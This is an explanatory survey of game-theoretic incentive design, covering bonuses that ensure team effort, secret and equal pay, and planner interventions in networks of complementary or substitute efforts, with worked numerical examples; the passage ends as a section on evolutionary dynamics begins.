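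| Bonuses | Total cost | Equilibria without randomising | Workers' payoffs if both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | Both work; both shirk | 1, 1 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | Both work | 3, 3 |
| 4 and 2 | 6 | Both work | 3, 1 |

With bonuses of 2, both workers will work if each expects the other to. But if each expects the other to shirk, both shirk, because working alone brings 2 × ½ − 1 = 0 and shirking brings 2 × ¼ = 0.5. Bonuses of 4 remove this equilibrium by making effort dominant for both, but only one worker needs a bonus that large. Once worker 1 has a bonus of 4 and is certain to work, worker 2 will work for 2.

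This is still a global intervention because both workers receive a bonus, but the planner can target the extra money that rules out mutual shirking. It has to give this extra money to one worker, and giving it to the other as well would be a waste. The drawback is that two people who do the same work at the same cost end up with 3 and 1.

A planner who could see effort and pay for it directly would need only 1 per worker, or 2 in total. If the planner sees only the result, the total rises to 4, and excluding the bad equilibrium as well raises it to 6. An outsider who sees each agent's action can often exclude a bad equilibrium with promises it never has to pay. This planner can't, because its payments are due when the project succeeds, which is the outcome it wants.

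### More workers and increasing returns

With more workers, the planner sets a different bonus for each. One worker gets enough to work even if everyone else shirks, and each of the others gets enough to work if only the better-paid workers do. For three workers with the same c and p, the bonuses are 8, 4 and 2. For ten, they run from 1,024 down to 2 and add up to 2,046. It would cost 10,240 to make effort dominant for all ten. Paying each the minimum of 2 would cost only 20, but they might then all shirk.

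The ladder of bonuses depends on how efforts combine. Winter showed that every cheapest scheme gives each worker a different bonus if and only if the technology has increasing returns to scale, meaning each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before. Suppose two workers succeed with probability ¼ if neither works, ¾ if one does and 1 if both do. Each worker now adds less when the other works, and so needs a bonus of 4 if the other works but only 2 if the other shirks. Joint effort is an equilibrium only if both receive at least 4, and a bonus of 4 already makes effort dominant. Equal pay is then the cheapest scheme, and guaranteeing one worker's effort does not reduce the bonus the other needs.

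Tiny differences in workers' costs of effort can determine their places on the ladder. Winter (2024), in lecture slides also called *Incentives and Discrimination*, gives an example with three workers whose costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, respectively. The top of the ladder multiplies a worker's cost by 8, so the planner saves a little by putting the worker with the lowest cost there. That worker gets about twice the bonus of the next, whose cost is only one part in 100,000 higher.

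### Divide and conquer

The same logic applies when the planner can see what agents do, as long as each agent is keener to act when others act, as with investors in a shared venture or customers of a product that becomes more useful as more people use it. In *Contracting for Coordination*, Halac (2024) gives an example in which two agents can each take an action that costs an agent 1 if the other also acts and 2 otherwise. If the planner pays each agent 1 for acting, there is an equilibrium in which both act, but also one in which neither does. If the planner pays one agent 2 and the other 1, the only equilibrium is for both to act.

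This strategy is known as "divide and conquer". In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) examined the effects of forbidding a planner to offer different contracts to different agents, and of the planner being unable to steer agents to the equilibrium it prefers. Both restrictions reduce total trade if agents are keener to trade with the planner when others do, but have little or no effect if agents are less keen when others do. Segal also found that both typically reduce inefficiency. The planner serves its own interests and may ignore the effects of its contracts on other agents, so a ban on unequal offers can improve welfare even though it makes the planner's job harder.

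*Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan 2025) extended the strategy to agents with many possible actions, some of which may be substitutes. In Chan's model, divide and conquer is the best policy even if the planner is only moderately pessimistic about which equilibrium the agents will play. But the planner must be unable to make one agent's payment depend on what another does. If it can, it usually has cheaper ways to exclude bad equilibria. In Halac's example, it could promise each agent 2 if it acts alone and 1 if both act. Joint action would then cost 2 rather than 3, and the agents would be paid equally.

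### Secret bonuses

In Winter's model, workers know each other's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport dropped this assumption and reached the opposite conclusion about equal pay. Their planner announces how it will randomly draw the bonuses, then privately tells each worker only their own.

Suppose worker 1's bonus is either 4 or 2, with equal probability, and worker 2 doesn't know which. Worker 1 is certain to work with a bonus of 4, so even a pessimistic worker 2 must assume at least an even chance that worker 1 works. Worker 2's effort then adds at least ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8 to the chance of success, so a bonus of 8/3, or about 2.67, covers its cost. Since worker 2 is now certain to work, worker 1 will work even with a bonus of 2. The planner pays worker 1 an average of 3 and worker 2 about 2.67, for a total of about 5.67 instead of 6.

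This saves money because reassurance that the other will work reduces a worker's necessary bonus most when the worker has none. Moving a worker from certainty that the other shirks to an even chance reduces the bonus by 1.33, from 4 to 2.67. Moving the worker from an even chance to certainty that the other works reduces it by only 0.67, from 2.67 to 2. The open scheme gives all the reassurance to one worker, which costs more than sharing it between the two.

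The planner can go further by keeping both workers uncertain. Let it choose one of three pairs of bonuses at random:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| Pair B | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| Pair C | 2.67 | 2 | 4.67 |

Worker 1 works if its bonus is 4, whatever worker 2 does. If worker 2's bonus is 2.67, worker 1's is either 4 or 2.67, so there is at least an even chance that worker 1 works, which is enough for worker 2 to work too. If worker 1's bonus is 2.67, worker 2's is either 2.67 or 2, so there is at least an even chance that worker 2 works, and worker 1 works too. If worker 2's bonus is 2, worker 2 knows that worker 1 has 2.67 and will work, so worker 2 also works. The average cost is about 5.56.

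Halac and colleagues extend this chain as far as the planner likes. The planner picks a random whole number from 1 to m and secretly chooses one worker as leader. It gives the leader that number and the other worker the next one up. A worker with number 1 must be the leader and gets a bonus of 4. A worker with number m + 1 can't be the leader and gets 2. A worker with any number in between has an even chance of being the leader and gets 2.67. A worker with number 1 works regardless of what the other does, so a worker with number 2 also works, and so on up the chain. The average total cost is 16/3 + 2/(3m), which is 5.40 when m = 10. As m grows, the cost approaches 5.33 and both workers almost always get the same bonus.

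An openly announced bonus of 2.67 for each worker would leave mutual shirking as an equilibrium, because fear would still be +1/3 even though greed would be −1/3. Nearly the same payments work when they are secret, because neither worker can rule out the chain that starts with the rare bonus of 4.

Halac and colleagues proved that no scheme of this kind can do better, and that with identical workers the planner gets close to the lowest cost only if their bonuses are almost always nearly equal. The advantage over the open ladder grows quickly with the size of the team. By their formula, each of n identical workers needs nc/(1 − pⁿ), so ten workers with c = 1 and p = ½ cost about 100 in total, compared with 2,046 under the open ladder.

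Long chains require a lot of reasoning from the workers, though. If m is 100, a worker numbered 90 must trust a ninety-step argument in which each step depends on the other worker having followed the one before. In the open scheme, worker 2 only has to see that a bonus of 4 makes worker 1 work. A planner that doubts its workers' reasoning could settle for the first secret scheme, at 5.67, which needs at most three steps and achieves half of the possible saving.

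### What workers can show each other

The saving also depends on workers being unable to prove their pay to each other. Halac and colleagues show that if workers can reveal their contracts before they choose, there is an equilibrium in which everyone does, because the others would assume the worst about the bonus of anyone who refused. Two workers who have shown each other bonuses of 2.67 are back in a Stag Hunt and may both shirk. To be certain that both work, the planner must again pay 6. Halac and colleagues suggest this is one reason many private employers in the United States forbid staff to discuss salaries.

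Other kinds of openness reduce the bonuses needed to motivate effort. Suppose worker 2 can see whether worker 1 works before deciding whether to work. With a bonus of 2, worker 2 will copy worker 1. Worker 1 then raises the chance of success from ¼ to 1 by working, so a bonus of 4/3 is enough for worker 1. The total falls to 3.33, less than under any of the secret schemes. Winter (2010), in *Transparency and incentives among peers*, found more generally that when tasks are complementary, the cost of incentives falls as workers see more of each other's effort. An employer in this position would want to let workers see each other's effort but keep their pay secret.

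In his slides, Winter shows that equal bonuses at the lowest rate are enough if workers can talk and coordinate, so that a group switches together whenever all its members would gain. If two workers are each offered a bonus of 2, each gets 0.5 if both shirk and 1 if both work. They would therefore agree to work, and the planner would pay 4 in total.

The workers also have to believe that the planner draws the bonuses the way it says it does. A worker who receives 2.67 can't check that the other had a chance of getting 4, and the planner would save money in the short run by cheating. *Private contracting with externalities* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2017) studies private offers to agents who don't change their beliefs about other agents' offers when their own offer surprises them. Divide-and-conquer offers can't arise in equilibrium in that setting, although they can when offers are public.

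Still more secrecy can bring the average cost close to 4. Suppose the planner marks each worker "safe" with probability 0.1, independently, and "conditional" otherwise. A safe worker gets 4 for success. A conditional worker gets 20 for success if the other worker is safe and nothing otherwise. Safe workers work whatever the other does. A conditional worker can be paid only when the other is safe and therefore working, so effort raises expected pay by 0.1 × 20 × ½ = 1, which just covers its cost. The average total is 4.4, and it approaches 4 as safe workers become rarer. But conditional workers must work without knowing what they will earn, which Halac and colleagues consider possibly unrealistic.

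### Better monitoring, different teams and unequal workers

A planner can also spend money on monitoring. If it could see whether each task was completed, it could pay each worker 2 for completing their own. Effort would raise a worker's chance of the bonus from ½ to 1 whatever the other did, so 4 in total would guarantee that both work. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2024), in *Monitoring Teams*, studied planners who can observe the joint performance of smaller groups within a team. They found that a planner that must exclude bad equilibria always uses all the monitoring it has, and that the best groups are of equal size and mix workers with high and low costs of effort.

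Redesigning the work can have the same effect. In *Incentives and discrimination*, Hatakeyama (2025) let the planner choose how tasks combine as well as the bonuses. Suppose two consultants must produce an analysis and a report. If one does the analysis and the other the report, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of both, one consultant's effort alone gives a 50% chance of success. Each consultant's effort then adds ½ to the chance of success whatever the other does, so with c = 1 a bonus of 2 each is enough to guarantee effort. Hatakeyama proved that when the planner can freely choose how tasks combine, the cheapest arrangement always pays identical workers equally. Few employers can choose so freely. For example, a surgeon and an anaesthetist can't each do half of both jobs.

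A planner can have reason to pay identical workers unequally even when their tasks are not complementary. Yildirim (2023), in *Free-riding and Unequal Pay in Symmetric Teams*, modelled a team working towards a breakthrough, where one worker's effort can fully replace another's. Each worker is tempted to wait for the others to do the work. Every set of bonuses leads to a single equilibrium, so the planner has no bad one to rule out, but it can still be cheapest to pay one worker much more and have that worker do much more. A worker who does most of the work has little of the others' work to wait for, and so needs less compensation for not procrastinating. If the planner could contract on effort directly, free-riding would no longer be a reason for unequal pay, and it would pay everyone the same. Coordination can be a reason even then: in Halac's two-agent example, the planner can see and pay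 for each action and still pays unequally.

When workers differ, a scheme with equal bonuses can still depend on one worker being sure that the other will work. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) gives an example with two workers, each with an effort cost of 1. Effort raises worker 1's chance of completing their task from ½ to 1, and worker 2's from ⅔ to 1. Even if worker 2 shirks, worker 1's effort adds ½ × ⅔ = ⅓ to the project's chance of success, so a bonus of 3 guarantees that worker 1 works. Once worker 1 is certain to work, worker 2's effort also adds ⅓, so worker 2 also needs a bonus of 3. The cheapest scheme happens to pay both workers equally, although only worker 1 has a dominant strategy.

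Hoffman and colleagues apply this to the National Basketball Association, where every member of the 2021–22 championship team received the same playoff bonus of $371,233. With two fitted parameters, their model closely matched the typical spread of ability within a team. This match is weak evidence about why the bonuses are equal, since a league that wanted to avoid quarrels would also pay everyone the same.

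Differences between workers have a less abrupt effect when bonuses are secret. In the two-worker example, it is worth keeping the workers uncertain about their rank until one's cost of effort is four times the other's. If the costs are 1 and 2.25, the best bonuses are about 3.33 and 5. The worker with the higher cost gets a larger bonus, but it is a smaller multiple of that worker's cost.

### Fairness and secrecy

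The total payment measures the planner's spending, not welfare. Suppose success is worth V to the planner. If both work, the combined payoff of the workers and the planner is V − 2 whatever the bonuses, because a bonus only moves money from the planner to a worker. The workers' own payoffs sum to 4 under the open ladder and about 3.33 under the best secret scheme. So if the planner would pay for joint effort under either scheme, secrecy only leaves the workers with less money and the planner with more. Secrecy increases welfare only when it makes joint effort worth paying for. The project has a ¼ chance of success even if the planner pays nothing, so joint effort adds ¾ of V. That covers the bonuses once V exceeds 8 under the open ladder, or about 7.11 under the best secret scheme. Between those two values, secrecy gets both workers to work when otherwise neither would. This assumes that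 workers care only about average earnings. Halac and colleagues point out that if workers dislike risk or unequal outcomes, the steady secret bonuses, though lower, can be better for them overall than the ladder.

Workers may also resent unequal pay and work less. *Fair Team Contracts* (Chen, Castiglioni and Li, 2025) cites Akerlof and Yellen's finding that people withdraw effort in proportion to how far their wage falls below what they consider fair. In the two-worker example, if resentment makes effort twice as burdensome for the worker paid 2, that worker needs 4. The ladder then costs 8, the same as equal pay, and part of that money now compensates for the added burden, which is a real loss of welfare.

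Chen, Castiglioni and Li propose a fairness test that allows some inequality. Pay is fair if no worker would gain by swapping shares of the proceeds with another, after everyone has reconsidered whether to work. Winter's ladder fails this test because if the two workers swapped bonuses, both would still work and the one with the bonus of 2 would get 4 instead.

Their results cover teams in which each extra worker adds no more than the last. In one example, effort costs each worker 0.05, and one adds 0.5 to the project's expected value while the other adds 0.25. The cheapest contract gives the stronger worker 10% of the proceeds and the weaker one 20%, because the weaker worker's effort adds less and so takes a larger share to be worthwhile. The cheapest fair contract raises the stronger worker's share to about 13%. Equal pay would require 20% each. In general, the best fair contract sets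 a minimum share and pays more only to workers who need more than that to work. It earns the planner at most about 1.445 times as much as the best equal-pay contract.

Some organisations insist on equal pay. *Multi-Agent Non-Discriminatory Contracts* (2026) gives the example of the British wholesaler Suma Wholefoods. The cost of equal pay depends on how much the workers differ. In *Equal-Pay Contracts*, Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2026) calculated how many times more a planner could earn if it could pay workers different amounts. In the worst case, this factor grows very slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n for n workers. However, they assume that the workers play the equilibrium the planner prefers, so the result leaves out the cost of preventing everyone from shirking together. In Winter's model that cost can be large. Requiring bonuses to be equal and public would raise the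 bill for two identical workers from 6 to 8, and for ten from 2,046 to 10,240.

Secret pay can weaken trust in an employer and make it harder for workers to see how their pay depends on their performance, although openness can also discourage those who discover that they earn less. Secrecy also makes prejudice harder to detect. In the model of Halac and colleagues, a planner with secret contracts loses money by paying identical workers differently, so if an employer with secret contracts does this, the need to coordinate effort can't explain it.

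## Agents whose efforts affect their neighbours in a network

In Winter's team, each worker's effort matters equally to all the others, but in many groups it matters only to a few. Pupils study harder when their own friends do, and a programmer who tests a piece of code saves work for the colleagues who use it. A planner who wants to influence such a group must decide whose incentives to change, by how much and in which direction. Galeotti and colleagues worked out the planner's best policy when agents respond to the efforts of their neighbours in a network. A link means that one agent's effort affects another's incentives, whether or not either can observe the other.

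### The model

Agent i's payoff is

aᵢ(bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ) − ½aᵢ²

Here aᵢ is agent i's effort, gᵢⱼ is the strength of its link with agent j, and the last term is the cost of effort. As before, bᵢ is the agent's standalone incentive, and β is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The payoff can also include effects of other agents' efforts that don't change agent i's best reply, such as the smoke from a friend's cigarettes.

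The best reply is therefore aᵢ = bᵢ + β Σⱼ gᵢⱼaⱼ, and the equilibrium has to solve these equations for all agents at once:

a* = (I − βG)⁻¹b

In this formula, a* and b are lists with one entry per agent, G is the table of link strengths, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + βG + β²G² + …, which adds up an agent's own incentive, the influence of its neighbours, the influence of their neighbours, and so on. Galeotti and colleagues assume that this sum converges, which for two agents with a link of strength 1 requires β to lie between −1 and 1.

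The planner moves first and changes the standalone incentives from their original values b̂ to new values b. The sum of the squared changes, Σ(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ)², must not exceed the planner's budget C. The planner maximises welfare without subtracting what it spends. If there are no further effects between agents, each agent's equilibrium payoff is half the square of its effort, so welfare is ½ Σaᵢ². Galeotti and colleagues call this case the investment game.

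### Patterns that grow and patterns that fade

A change to one agent's incentive spreads through the network in a complicated way. Galeotti and colleagues simplify the problem by splitting every intervention into principal components. A principal component is a pattern of changes across the agents that keeps its shape as they respond to each other. If the planner changes incentives in this pattern, efforts change in the same pattern, multiplied by an amplification factor:

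1/(1 − βλ)

The patterns are the eigenvectors of G, and λ is each pattern's eigenvalue. λ is high when linked agents move in the same direction and negative when most of them move in opposite directions.

Two linked agents have two such patterns. In the first, both incentives rise equally, and λ is 1. In the second, one incentive rises and the other falls by the same amount, and λ is −1. If β is 0.5, the first pattern doubles and the second shrinks to two thirds. If β is −0.5, the first shrinks to two thirds and the second doubles.

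Raising one agent's incentive by 1 combines these patterns equally, as (+0.5, +0.5) plus (+0.5, −0.5). With β = 0.5, the resulting effort changes are (+1, +1) and (+0.33, −0.33), which add up to (+1.33, +0.67). With β = −0.5, they are (+0.33, +0.33) and (+1, −1), which add up to (+1.33, −0.67). In either case, changing only one agent's incentive uses half the budget on a pattern that shrinks.

Three agents connected in a line have three basic patterns of change. In the first, all three rise, with the middle agent rising about 1.41 times as much as each end. In the second, one end rises, the other falls, and the middle agent does not change. In the third, both ends rise and the middle agent falls by about 1.41 times as much as each end rises. The first pattern grows most when the agents' efforts are complements, and the third when they are substitutes.

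The size of an agent's change in the first pattern is its eigenvector centrality, which measures how well connected it is to other well-connected agents. Under complements, the planner gives most weight to this pattern, so the intervention tends to push everyone the same way and central agents the most. Under substitutes, the planner gives most weight to the last pattern, which pushes neighbours in opposite directions. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate substitutes with the team of programmers. If the planner encourages two programmers who use the same code to test it more, each one's extra testing gives the other a reason to do less.

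The main theorem gives the exact weights. In the investment game, the planner should enlarge each component of the original incentives by the proportion

α/(m − α), where α = 1/(1 − βλ)²

The planner sets m, which is the same for all components, so that the plan uses the whole budget. When the budget is small, m is very large and the proportions are roughly in line with α. As the budget grows, m falls towards the largest α, and the component with that α dominates.

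Suppose the pair of agents start with incentives of 1.2 and 0.8, so their common part is 1 and each differs from it by 0.2. If β is 0.5, α is nine times larger for the common part than for the difference, and a planner with a very small budget should raise the two incentives in the ratio 23 to 22. If β is −0.5, α is nine times larger for the difference, and the same planner should raise the first incentive and lower the second in the ratio 7 to 2. As the budget becomes very large, both ratios approach 1 to 1.

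### One agent or both

In the earlier example, two agents both start with an incentive of 1. If the planner has a budget of 1, it can raise one agent's incentive by 1 or both by about 0.71, since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. The last row shows the best plan for substitutes.

| Change in incentives | β = 0.5: efforts | β = 0.5: welfare | β = −0.5: efforts | β = −0.5: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2 | 4.00 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.44 |
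| +1, 0 | 3.33, 2.67 | 9.11 | 2, 0 | 2.00 |
| +0.71, +0.71 | 3.41, 3.41 | 11.66 | 1.14, 1.14 | 1.30 |
| +0.82, −0.57 | 2.71, 1.79 | 5.28 | 2.14, −0.64 | 2.50 |

Raising both agents' incentives equally is the best plan when their efforts are complements. If their efforts are substitutes, targeting one agent does better than an equal increase (2.00 versus 1.30), because raising both incentives makes each agent's effort discourage the other's.

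The best plan for substitutes also discourages the second agent directly. This pushes that agent's effort below zero, which makes sense only if the action can be negative, as when a firm sells off capacity. If efforts can't be negative, the single target is the best the planner can do, because discouraging the second agent further gains nothing once it has stopped working.

The best intervention also depends on the budget. These two agents start out identical, so the planner has no initial difference to enlarge. With a budget below about 0.03, pushing both equally is best even when their efforts are substitutes. Above that, the planner does better by driving their efforts apart, and it doesn't matter which agent it encourages.

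The same interventions affect the two agents' payoffs very differently. Under complements, the untargeted agent's payoff rises from 2 to 3.56. Under substitutes, the targeted agent's payoff rises from 0.22 to 2, while its neighbour's falls from 0.22 to 0. The equal push would give each agent 0.65. A planner that maximises the sum of payoffs therefore leaves one agent worse off, even though it could have helped both.

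### What a large budget simplifies

With a large budget, the direction of the best plan depends only on the network and on whether efforts are complements or substitutes. The planner can ignore the original incentives and spend the whole budget on the first or last pattern. In the line of three, the middle agent receives half of the budget and each end agent receives a quarter under either pattern.

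Galeotti and colleagues also calculate how large the budget must be. Under complements, the best plan yields at most a fraction ε more welfare than the simple one if

C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) × (α₁/α₂ − 1)⁻²

where ‖b̂‖² is the sum of the squared original incentives, and α₁ and α₂ belong to the first two patterns. For the pair with incentives of 1.2 and 0.8 and β = 0.5, a budget of 1.3 is enough to guarantee that the simple plan comes within 5% of the best.

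In many networks, the planner needs a much larger budget before it can use the simple plan. If a network consists of two communities with few links between them, the pattern in which everyone rises grows only slightly more than the pattern in which one community rises and the other falls. The planner then needs to know the original incentives to choose between the two patterns, unless its budget is very large. In a network without such divisions, the planner can use the simple plan with a much smaller budget.

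When efforts are substitutes, the simple plan works best if the agents fall into two sides with links only between the sides. Galeotti and colleagues compare such a network, whose two lowest eigenvalues are −3 and −1.64, with a similar-looking one whose two lowest are −2.62 and −2.30. The second network can be divided into two sides in two different ways that are almost equally good. With β = −0.1 and the same original incentives, the second network needs about 23 times the budget for the formula to give the same guarantee.

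### When effort is a burden or a nuisance

In the investment game, uneven effort raises the total payoff because each agent's payoff is proportional to the square of its effort, and the sum of squares rises with both the average and the spread. Other games with the same best replies can require a different policy, so pushing neighbours in opposite directions is not always right when efforts are substitutes.

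Galeotti and colleagues give the example of residents who clear snow from their street. One resident's work benefits the neighbours, who then do less, so their efforts are substitutes. In equilibrium, welfare is −Σaᵢ², where aᵢ is resident i's effort, so welfare is higher when residents do less work. A city councillor can therefore raise welfare by providing services that reduce the need for residents to clear snow. With a large enough budget, the councillor can give everyone the ideal level of service, so that no resident clears any snow.

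With a smaller budget, the councillor should change two identical neighbours' incentives by the same amount. Suppose both have b = 1 and β is −0.4. Without intervention, welfare is −1.02. If the councillor reduces both incentives by 0.71, welfare rises to −0.09. If the councillor changes only one, welfare reaches at most −0.86. The efforts are still substitutes, but the global intervention now produces much higher welfare than the targeted one.

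When actions are complements, the planner may also need to lower everyone's incentives. In Galeotti and colleagues' example of smoking, each friend's smoking makes a person want to smoke more and also harms them. If two friends have b = 1 and β = 0.5, each smokes 2 units. If each unit one friend smokes harms the other by more than 2, the planner should reduce both friends' incentives to smoke.

### How the planner's costs add up

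If the budget limits the total change in incentives rather than the squared change, a planner with a budget of 1 can raise one incentive by 1 or both by 0.5. When β = 0.5, welfare is 9.11 if the planner raises one incentive and 9.00 if it raises both. When β = −0.5, welfare is 2.00 and 1.00, respectively.

Both plans produce a total effort of 6 under complements. Targeting a single agent does slightly better only because it divides this effort unevenly. Galeotti and colleagues prove that in the investment game with this kind of budget, the best plan always changes just one agent's incentive.

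This depends on costs being almost exactly proportional to the change. If changing an agent's incentive by y costs y^p, then in the complements example, pushing all agents equally works better than targeting one once p exceeds about 1.03.

There are reasons to expect costs to rise faster than that. A head teacher who wants a pupil to study more would presumably start with the easiest form of encouragement and turn to harder ones later. Galeotti and colleagues also give a version with money payments, in which each point in the network is a large group of people who either act or don't. The cheapest people to persuade are those already almost willing. To persuade twice as many people in a group, the planner must also pay each of them twice as much on average, so the total cost rises with the square of the number persuaded.

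A subsidy for each unit of effort has a different cost, because the planner pays for all the effort the agent makes. In the complements example, a subsidy of 1 per unit to one agent costs 3.33 and gives the two agents a combined payoff of 9.11. Spending the same amount on equal subsidies for both would give them 9.50. After subtracting the planner's spending, welfare is 5.78 when one agent is subsidized and 6.16 when both are, compared with 4 without intervention.

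When efforts are substitutes, a subsidy to one agent costs 2 and gives the agents a combined payoff of 2. Welfare after subtracting the planner's spending is therefore 0, compared with 0.44 without the subsidy. Each agent's effort harms the other in this game, so the subsidy pays for more of a harmful activity. A tax that reduced both efforts to 0.5 would raise welfare to 0.5, counting the revenue. The increase from 0.44 to 2.00 in the table is a real welfare gain only if the planner makes effort more rewarding in itself, for example by improving an agent's tools, and spends little doing so.

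### The key player

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, asked which agent a planner should remove to reduce total effort the most, and called this agent the key player. The question arises in work on crime, where each offender's activity encourages others to offend more.

Their answer starts from Bonacich centrality, which adds up all the paths that begin at an agent, including those that revisit agents, and weights each path by a factor of β per step. If every agent has b = 1, each agent's equilibrium effort equals its centrality. For two linked agents with β = 0.5, each agent's centrality is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2.

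Removing an agent eliminates its own effort and also reduces the efforts of everyone it was encouraging. The total loss, which Ballester and colleagues call intercentrality, is

cᵢ = (agent i's centrality)² / mᵢᵢ

where mᵢᵢ is the weighted number of paths that lead from agent i back to itself, including the path of length zero. In the pair, mᵢᵢ is 4/3 and cᵢ is therefore 3. Total effort does fall by 3 if one agent leaves, from 4 to the 1 that the other makes alone.

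The agent who works hardest need not be the key player. Ballester and colleagues give an example with eleven agents, where one agent forms a bridge between two groups of five. Everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it, and the bridge is linked to two members of each group. With β = 0.2, the figures are:

| | Effort of each | Fall in total effort if one is removed |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 8.33 | 41.67 |
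| The bridge's four neighbours | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| The other six | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The agent that connects the two groups has fewer links than its neighbours and makes less effort, but removing it stops the groups from encouraging each other. With β = 0.1, indirect effects are weaker, and each of that agent's neighbours is a better target for removal than the agent is.

Raising an agent's b by 1 increases total effort by that agent's Bonacich centrality. With β = 0.2, a planner who wants more effort should encourage one of the bridge's neighbours, which adds 9.17, rather than the bridge, which adds 8.33, even though removing the bridge would reduce total effort the most.

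The difference is even larger for a planner with a large squared budget who wants to maximise welfare. Such a planner should raise all eleven incentives by fairly similar amounts. The bridge's neighbours get the largest increase, the bridge gets 91% of that, and the other six agents get 83%.

A planner who can remove two agents should choose them together, rather than remove the key player and then look for the next one. In the example, leaving the bridge and removing one of its neighbours from each group reduces total effort to about 24, while removing key players one at a time leaves it at 35.

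### What the planner needs to know

The theorem assumes that the planner knows everyone's original incentives, but often it will have only a rough idea of them. Galeotti and colleagues show that if the planner can add a fixed amount to each incentive, it should act as if every incentive equalled its expected value. Uncertainty affects expected welfare only through the variances of the incentives and the correlations between them, which fixed additions don't change.

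A planner may also be able to influence how uncertain events affect the agents, for example by stabilising the price of something that firms buy. Suppose each agent's incentive in the pair is either 0.75 or 1.25, with equal probability. When efforts are complements (β = 0.5), expected welfare is 4.25 if the two incentives always move together and 4.03 if they always move in opposite directions. When efforts are substitutes (β = −0.5), the corresponding figures are 0.47 and 0.69. A planner maximising expected welfare would therefore prefer shared shocks under complements and opposite shocks under substitutes, while a planner who wanted steady efforts would try to suppress those same shocks.

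Not knowing the network is a more serious problem, because the network determines which patterns grow. A planner who wrongly believes that the two agents' efforts are complements would push both equally and reach 1.30, when targeting only one would have given 2.00. Asking the agents about their links may not help much, because each gains most from being the single target.

*Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) points out that earlier work assumed the planner knows the network, the agents' types, or both. It instead studies a planner who has to learn about an unknown network from agents with private information.

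*Learning to target with network interference* (2026) considers a planner that learns by trying interventions and observing the results, when treating one person may also affect a few others. A planner that ignores these effects does substantially worse than the best policy, and even limited knowledge of the network can make learning much faster. But the planner needs some estimate of how many links there are, from earlier knowledge or a pilot study, and it still has to experiment on the people it wants to help.

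### Changing the links as well

A planner may be able to change the network itself, for example by encouraging firms to collaborate. In *Welfare and Distributional Effects of Joint Intervention in Networks*, Kor and Zhou (2022) let the planner change both standalone incentives and the strength of links, again at a cost that rises with the square of each change. Links have a maximum strength, which keeps efforts from growing without limit.

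If the original incentives are close to zero and the budget is moderate, the planner should change each link in proportion to the product of the centralities of the two agents it connects. When efforts are complements, this strengthens every link, and those between central agents the most. When they are substitutes, it strengthens links between the two sides of the network and weakens links within each side.

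Being able to change links always increases the maximum welfare, but it can also increase inequality. At moderate budgets, the planner strengthens the links of agents who were already well placed. At large budgets, changing links reduces inequality. Under complements, the best network links everyone to everyone else at full strength, so all agents have the same centrality and payoff. If the planner can't change the links, inequality persists however much it spends. In the line of three, for example, payoffs under complements approach the ratio 1 to 2 to 1 as the budget grows.

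When efforts are substitutes, a large budget leads to a network of two equal-sized sides, with every possible link between them and none within them. Kor and Zhou find that payoffs are equal here too, but one side makes positive efforts and the other negative ones. If efforts couldn't fall below zero, the second side would make no effort and receive no payoff.

### Subsidising agents or subsidising links

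In Kor and Zhou's model, the planner sets the links directly, whereas in Dasaratha and Shah's *Network Interventions* (2026), the agents choose their own. Dasaratha and Shah ask whether a planner with a fixed budget should subsidise effort or links. Efforts are complements, and each agent chooses its effort and its investment in each link at the same time. The planner wants to increase some measure that rises with every agent's effort, such as total research by a group of firms. This measure leaves out the costs of effort and links, so it is not a measure of welfare.

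Whether the planner should subsidise a link depends on s, the value that the link has for the agents apart from its effect on their work. For two students, s is positive if they enjoy each other's company and negative if they would rather not meet. Dasaratha and Shah prove that the planner should never subsidise a link for which s is zero or more. If s is negative, but the two agents still invest in their link and the planner subsidises both their efforts, it should subsidise the link as well.

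These results hold because the two kinds of subsidy have closely related effects. A stronger link makes both agents work harder, and more work makes them invest more in their link. Any small increase in a link subsidy therefore has the same effect on the planner's goal as some pair of small increases in effort subsidies, so the planner only has to compare their costs.

Suppose that two agents each make an effort of 2, spillovers have a strength of 0.1, and investing an amount g in a link costs ½g². The planner currently pays no subsidies, and it can set the link subsidy rate for each agent separately. Suppose it raises the rate for one agent by 0.01. Raising both agents' effort subsidies by 0.002 has the same effect and costs 0.008.

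If s is 0.5, the agents already have a link of strength 1.8, so the link subsidy costs 0.018, and most of that pays for a connection they would have formed anyway. If s is −0.3, the link has a strength of only 0.2, so the subsidy costs 0.002 and becomes the cheaper way to achieve the same result.

In Dasaratha and Shah's basic model, the result against link subsidies holds however costly links are to form. They also give a numerical example in which the best policy includes subsidies for effort even though the planner cares only about the strength of the links. Outside the basic model, the result against link subsidies holds if the cost of links rises steeply enough and spillovers rise at most in proportion to effort.

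The conclusion can reverse if agents form links without considering the effort they will exert later. For example, students may choose their friends for purely social reasons, while a school cares about how much they study. Subsidising effort then does nothing to strengthen friendships. Dasaratha and Shah show that if existing links are so strong that spillovers almost make efforts grow without limit, the planner should subsidise only links. Efforts are then so large that subsidising each unit becomes very expensive, while the cost of subsidising links stays bounded.

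This reversal was derived for an extreme case, in which a best policy exists only if the planner's budget also shrinks towards zero. For ordinary networks with fixed habits of friendship, the choice between the two subsidies still depends on the details. Before using either subsidy, a school would need to find out whether its pupils choose their friends with studying in mind.

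## A large population that copies its successful neighbours

In a network game, every agent plays its best reply, so a planner can predict the result by solving for the equilibrium. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study natural selection, makes a weaker assumption about the agents. Each one follows a strategy, collects a score from its encounters, and then copies another agent that scored better, rather than learning from its own rewards.

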